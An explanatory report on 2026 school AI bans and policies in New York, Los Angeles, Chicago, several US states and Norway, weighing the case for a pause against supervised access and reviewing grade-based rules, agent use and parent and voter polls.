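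New York City's school AI ban exempts assistive technology in a student's disability plan, according to the district's policy page, New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Other students with disabilities and students learning English also keep the tools they need. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI but can't use it to grade or make decisions about students. In April 2027, an advisory coalition will recommend what to do next. Eight days before school started, the city still hadn't made clear which products the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

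The Los Angeles ban affects an estimated 378,000 students across all grades, but only on the district's laptops and tablets. Dale reports that a web filter called Lightspeed blocks any site or app it categorises as an AI tool. The filter also works on a personal device if the student signs in to a district profile. Otherwise, the district has no rule or mechanism to stop students from using AI at home for schoolwork.

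Board members were surprised to learn of the Los Angeles ban on 2 September, although the district said it had restricted access since the school year began (Wickham, 2026, *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*). Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. A committee will meet until April 2027 to work out a longer-term policy.

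Both districts have reversed a ban before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so in January 2023, but both were moving towards looser rules within months, according to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In March 2026, New York proposed letting individual teachers make most decisions about student use, then shelved the draft after parents objected.

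### Chicago, smaller districts and Norway

About half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms, according to *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026). Chicago had not adopted one by early December, but on 3 December its chief information officer promised to filter out the AI summaries in Google Search after a week of testing, according to *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026). Los Angeles already filters them out. In September it had only told students not to interact with the summaries, which are hard to avoid because they appear at the top of the page.

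Sequeira also found districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington that had blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT. Some of these districts allow approved products under a teacher's supervision. Parents and teachers in Baltimore are campaigning for a ban, according to *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* (Lora, 2026). Norway went further than any American state by banning generative AI in primary schools nationally in June, according to *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026).

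### Ohio and the other states

American states have mostly told districts to write rules instead of banning AI themselves. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. States Newsroom's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) describes the state's model policy, which recommends covering student and staff use, privacy, assessment, agreements with suppliers and third-party tools. Since these are recommendations, two districts could probably comply with opposite rules, but teachers can at least look up their own district's position.

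K-12 Dive lists similar requirements in Tennessee, Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), a tracker last updated in November 2026, lists at least 11 states with a comprehensive policy on AI in schools.

Oklahoma gives parents the most direct control. Its districts have until the 2027–28 school year to adopt a policy, and parents can opt a child out of student-facing AI without an academic penalty, according to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker 2026 State AI in Education Bills*. Scientific American reports that a new Utah law bans classroom screens through third grade, except for computer science and testing, a ban that would also keep out most AI products.

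### Rules that don't mention agents

New York's policy page and these summaries of the state laws do not mention agents, but the unions' contract with Microsoft has a separate clause on software that acts for a user.

New York defines generative AI as AI that creates new text, images or other content in response to instructions. An agent that writes a history essay clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether one that only copies deadlines into a calendar does. That agent seems to create nothing new, although a language model writes its commands. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, expects many such "edge cases". He told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that generative AI is now part of translation, read-aloud and presentation software, so a district can't simply switch it all off.

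The Los Angeles filter can block an agent that has its own website, but an agent built into a browser or a learning management system may not have a separate address to block. The district would have to find the built-in agent and turn it off, as it has reportedly done with some AI features in Google Classroom.

Oklahoma's law comes closest to regulating autonomy, because it requires AI use to be "educator-directed" and "human-in-the-loop". A district could reasonably read this as ruling out an agent that acts alone. It is less clear whether a teacher would have to approve each action or could check the results afterwards.

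### The case for a pause

New York's AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, teachers and students, wants to ban all AI from classrooms for two years. The best argument for this is that companies should show a product is safe and useful before schools give it to children. Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute told Wickham that nobody has tracked the long-term learning of students who use AI. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, wants the ban to cover high schools because teenagers may turn to chatbots for emotional support.

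Kelly Clancy, who leads another parents' group, believes bans can push companies to remove harmful features. She calls it "a lazy argument" to say that AI is everywhere, so schools shouldn't try to ban it. She's right that an imperfect ban can still be useful, since turning off the chatbot that writes essays has some value even if a presentation program still suggests layouts.

But schools learn little from a pause unless someone uses it to gather evidence. New York has promised only a "limited evaluation plan" for its pilots, and the coalition complains that the policy lacks ways to measure whether tools work.

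The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also wants strict limits. Tutor and Butcher (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, argue that schools adopted cheap Chromebooks and free apps before they understood the downsides, and could repeat the mistake with AI. They would put "tech ed over ed tech", which means teaching students how AI works without using it to teach every other subject. They would also require parents' consent, and they reject the Federal Trade Commission's view that a school can consent for parents under COPPA, because the statute doesn't say so.

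Tutor and Butcher's most distinctive proposal is to restrict chatbot tutors. If schools allow any, the tutors should cover a single subject and be unable to start or continue a conversation. Tutor and Butcher worry that children will form bonds with chatbots, and argue that struggling students most need a person. The second point is persuasive because a short-staffed school may be tempted to give the AI to those students.

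Their evidence on learning is weaker. They rely partly on a study of 54 people writing essays, in which ChatGPT users had the largest drop in brain connectivity, but this doesn't measure how much a school student learns. A ban on continued conversation would also rule out the Gemini lessons that raised maths scores in Sierra Leone. It would do little about agents, because an agent can hand in an essay with little conversation. Tutor and Butcher's more general advice, to regulate AI systems by what they do, would suit agents better.

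The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reviewed more than 400 studies and conducted hundreds of interviews for a January 2026 report. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* quotes its conclusion that AI tools "undermine children's foundational development". Brookings nevertheless groups its recommendations under "Prosper", "Prepare" and "Protect", so it wants students to benefit from AI and learn about it as well as be safe from it. The report is a "premortem", an exercise in imagining how something could go wrong in order to prevent it, which is useful for finding risks but not for estimating how common they are.

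### The case for supervised access

Many educators think students will use AI whatever schools do and are safer using it where an adult can help. Sue Thotz of Common Sense Media told States Newsroom that school may be the "only mandated safe space" for learning to use new technology. Noelle Ellerson Ng of AASA, the superintendents' association, said a school that blocks AI is "only one personal device away" from it.

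Their strongest argument concerns what schools can see. The Century Foundation cites an analysis by Securly, an online safety company, of data from more than 1,300 districts, which found that about one in five student interactions with generative AI involved cheating, self-harm, bullying or other worrying behaviour. A school can respond to such messages only if students send them on its own system.

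However, the same figure shows that students also misuse AI on school systems, where access is supervised only if someone has the time to do it. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, half of students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers.

### Does a ban reduce use or move it?

The best evidence on whether school blocks reduce AI use is the Common Sense Media survey. More than half of the students who had encountered a block had switched to a personal device. The rest hadn't, so blocks may well reduce use somewhat. But the survey doesn't show how much AI those students used before or after the block, and some may have got round it in another way.

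The districts' own records can't show whether a ban reduces students' use of AI or moves it to their phones. Lightspeed measures app use on Los Angeles district devices to the second, but its figures for AI would fall to almost nothing after a ban even if every student had switched to a phone. To find out, a district would need to survey students anonymously about their AI use on all devices, before and after a ban. Chicago has no moratorium yet, so it could still run the first survey.

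A ban on school AI could increase the number of students using agents for homework if even a small share of them switched to personal accounts. For example, a 14-year-old who loses the Gemini tab in Classroom might turn to a personal ChatGPT account, which includes a browser agent. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and many of these students may have been using personal accounts already.

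Districts have reason to combine a ban with some control over the school's own site. In Los Angeles, for example, a student who can open the learning management system without signing in to a district profile could probably still let a personal agent use it.

### Does access at school teach judgement?

There is even less evidence for this claim. The trials of AI tutors measured maths scores and grades, not whether students became better at deciding when to use AI. In Sierra Leone, students asked for solutions less often as the trial went on, but they may only have learned that asking didn't work. They might have behaved differently with an ordinary chatbot at home.

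Giving students access to AI also doesn't mean that anyone teaches them about it. Only about half of the students in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey had received any training or information about AI from their school, and few had heard about its risks. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that schools must teach students which thinking to do themselves, since a ban doesn't cover their own devices. This is sensible, but a teacher can start teaching this with a printed chatbot reply, without student accounts.

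New York's pilots might provide some evidence. One of the tools, Playlab, has students examine AI's answers for bias and poor reasoning. The district could later give those students and others a flawed answer and see who notices the mistake. A school could also test whether students notice when an agent's approval request lists the wrong recipient.

Justin Reich of MIT told States Newsroom that much of the current guidance, including the documents behind the moratoria, belongs in a "we're making this up" column. He thinks everyone, including lawmakers, should be more open about how little they know, and that lawmakers should expect to revise their rules.

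### Access by grade

Many of the proposals fall between a full ban and open access, with different rules for older students.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers | Proposed in May 2026 | No student-facing AI in elementary school |
| Florida bill | Passed the Senate 37–1, died in the House | Restrictions before sixth grade, with exceptions for supervised use, translation and disability |
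| New York State bill | Introduced | Most AI banned through eighth grade |
| New York City | In force for 2026–27 | Banned through eighth grade, limited use in high school |
| Los Angeles, old policy | Replaced by the 2026–27 ban | Approved tools from age 13, after a lesson |
| Students' framework | Adopted in July 2026 as a proposal | Limited use from ninth grade, with a teacher's permission |

Robert Carroll, who introduced the New York State bill, distinguishes between giving a tool to adults and giving it to children "who have yet to master skills". This is a good argument for waiting, but it depends on skill, and grade is only a rough guide to skill. A ninth-grader who still can't structure a paragraph has the same reason to practise without AI as a seventh-grader. However, a school can easily check a student's grade, and a rule that every teacher can apply may work better than a more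 exact one.

The students' framework is the most detailed of these proposals. Ninety-eight high-school students from all 50 states debated it in Boston from 17 to 19 July and passed it by 82 votes to 16 (Langreo, 2026, *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here’s What It Includes*). It rejects both an outright ban and unrestricted use (AASA, 2026, *Students from All 50 States Produce National Framework for AI*). Students in every grade would have to write their own assignments. From ninth grade, they could use AI to brainstorm, study and edit if the teacher agreed and they disclosed the use.

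The students also proposed protections for when rules fail. Anyone accused of misusing AI could appeal, and several school officials would have to review the case. Teachers could ask for an oral defence or a handwritten test instead of relying on detection software. High-school students could refuse to use AI and get another assignment. These protections would help an honest student whose work looks too good, and perhaps one whose agent had opened a locked file.

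The organisers selected the students, and one organiser, Day of AI, provides lessons on AI, so the vote doesn't measure what teenagers in general want. The framework would bar an agent from writing the history essay, but AASA doesn't say in its summary whether an agent could log in to find the assignment or hand in work the student had written. Like the other grade rules, the framework sets out when students may use AI and for what kinds of work, but not which actions the software may take.

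### What voters and parents want

The Century Foundation's survey of 2,002 registered voters in May 2026 found strong support for government rules on technology and AI in classrooms. Of those surveyed, 49% wanted use kept to a minimum under government rules, 28% wanted schools to embrace technology that is proven to help, also under rules, and 23% would let schools decide. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want use kept to a minimum (54% to 47%).

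The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), which campaigns for limits on technology in childhood, commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,000 parents in July. IFS's *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reports that 75% supported a pause on introducing AI into schools and 25% opposed it. Since these figures add up to 100%, parents who weren't sure were probably either pushed to choose or left out. A pause on introducing AI is a milder measure than removing tools that students already use.

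Opinion looks more mixed when pollsters ask about particular uses or allow a middle answer. In an Echelon Insights survey that Education Week (2026) reported in March, 52% of parents saw equal benefits and downsides in school AI tools. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* found that support among 2,006 voters in July ranged from 12% to 63%, depending on the AI's purpose. A district surveying parents about agents should therefore ask separately about software that explains an assignment, software that reads a student's files and software that hands in the work.
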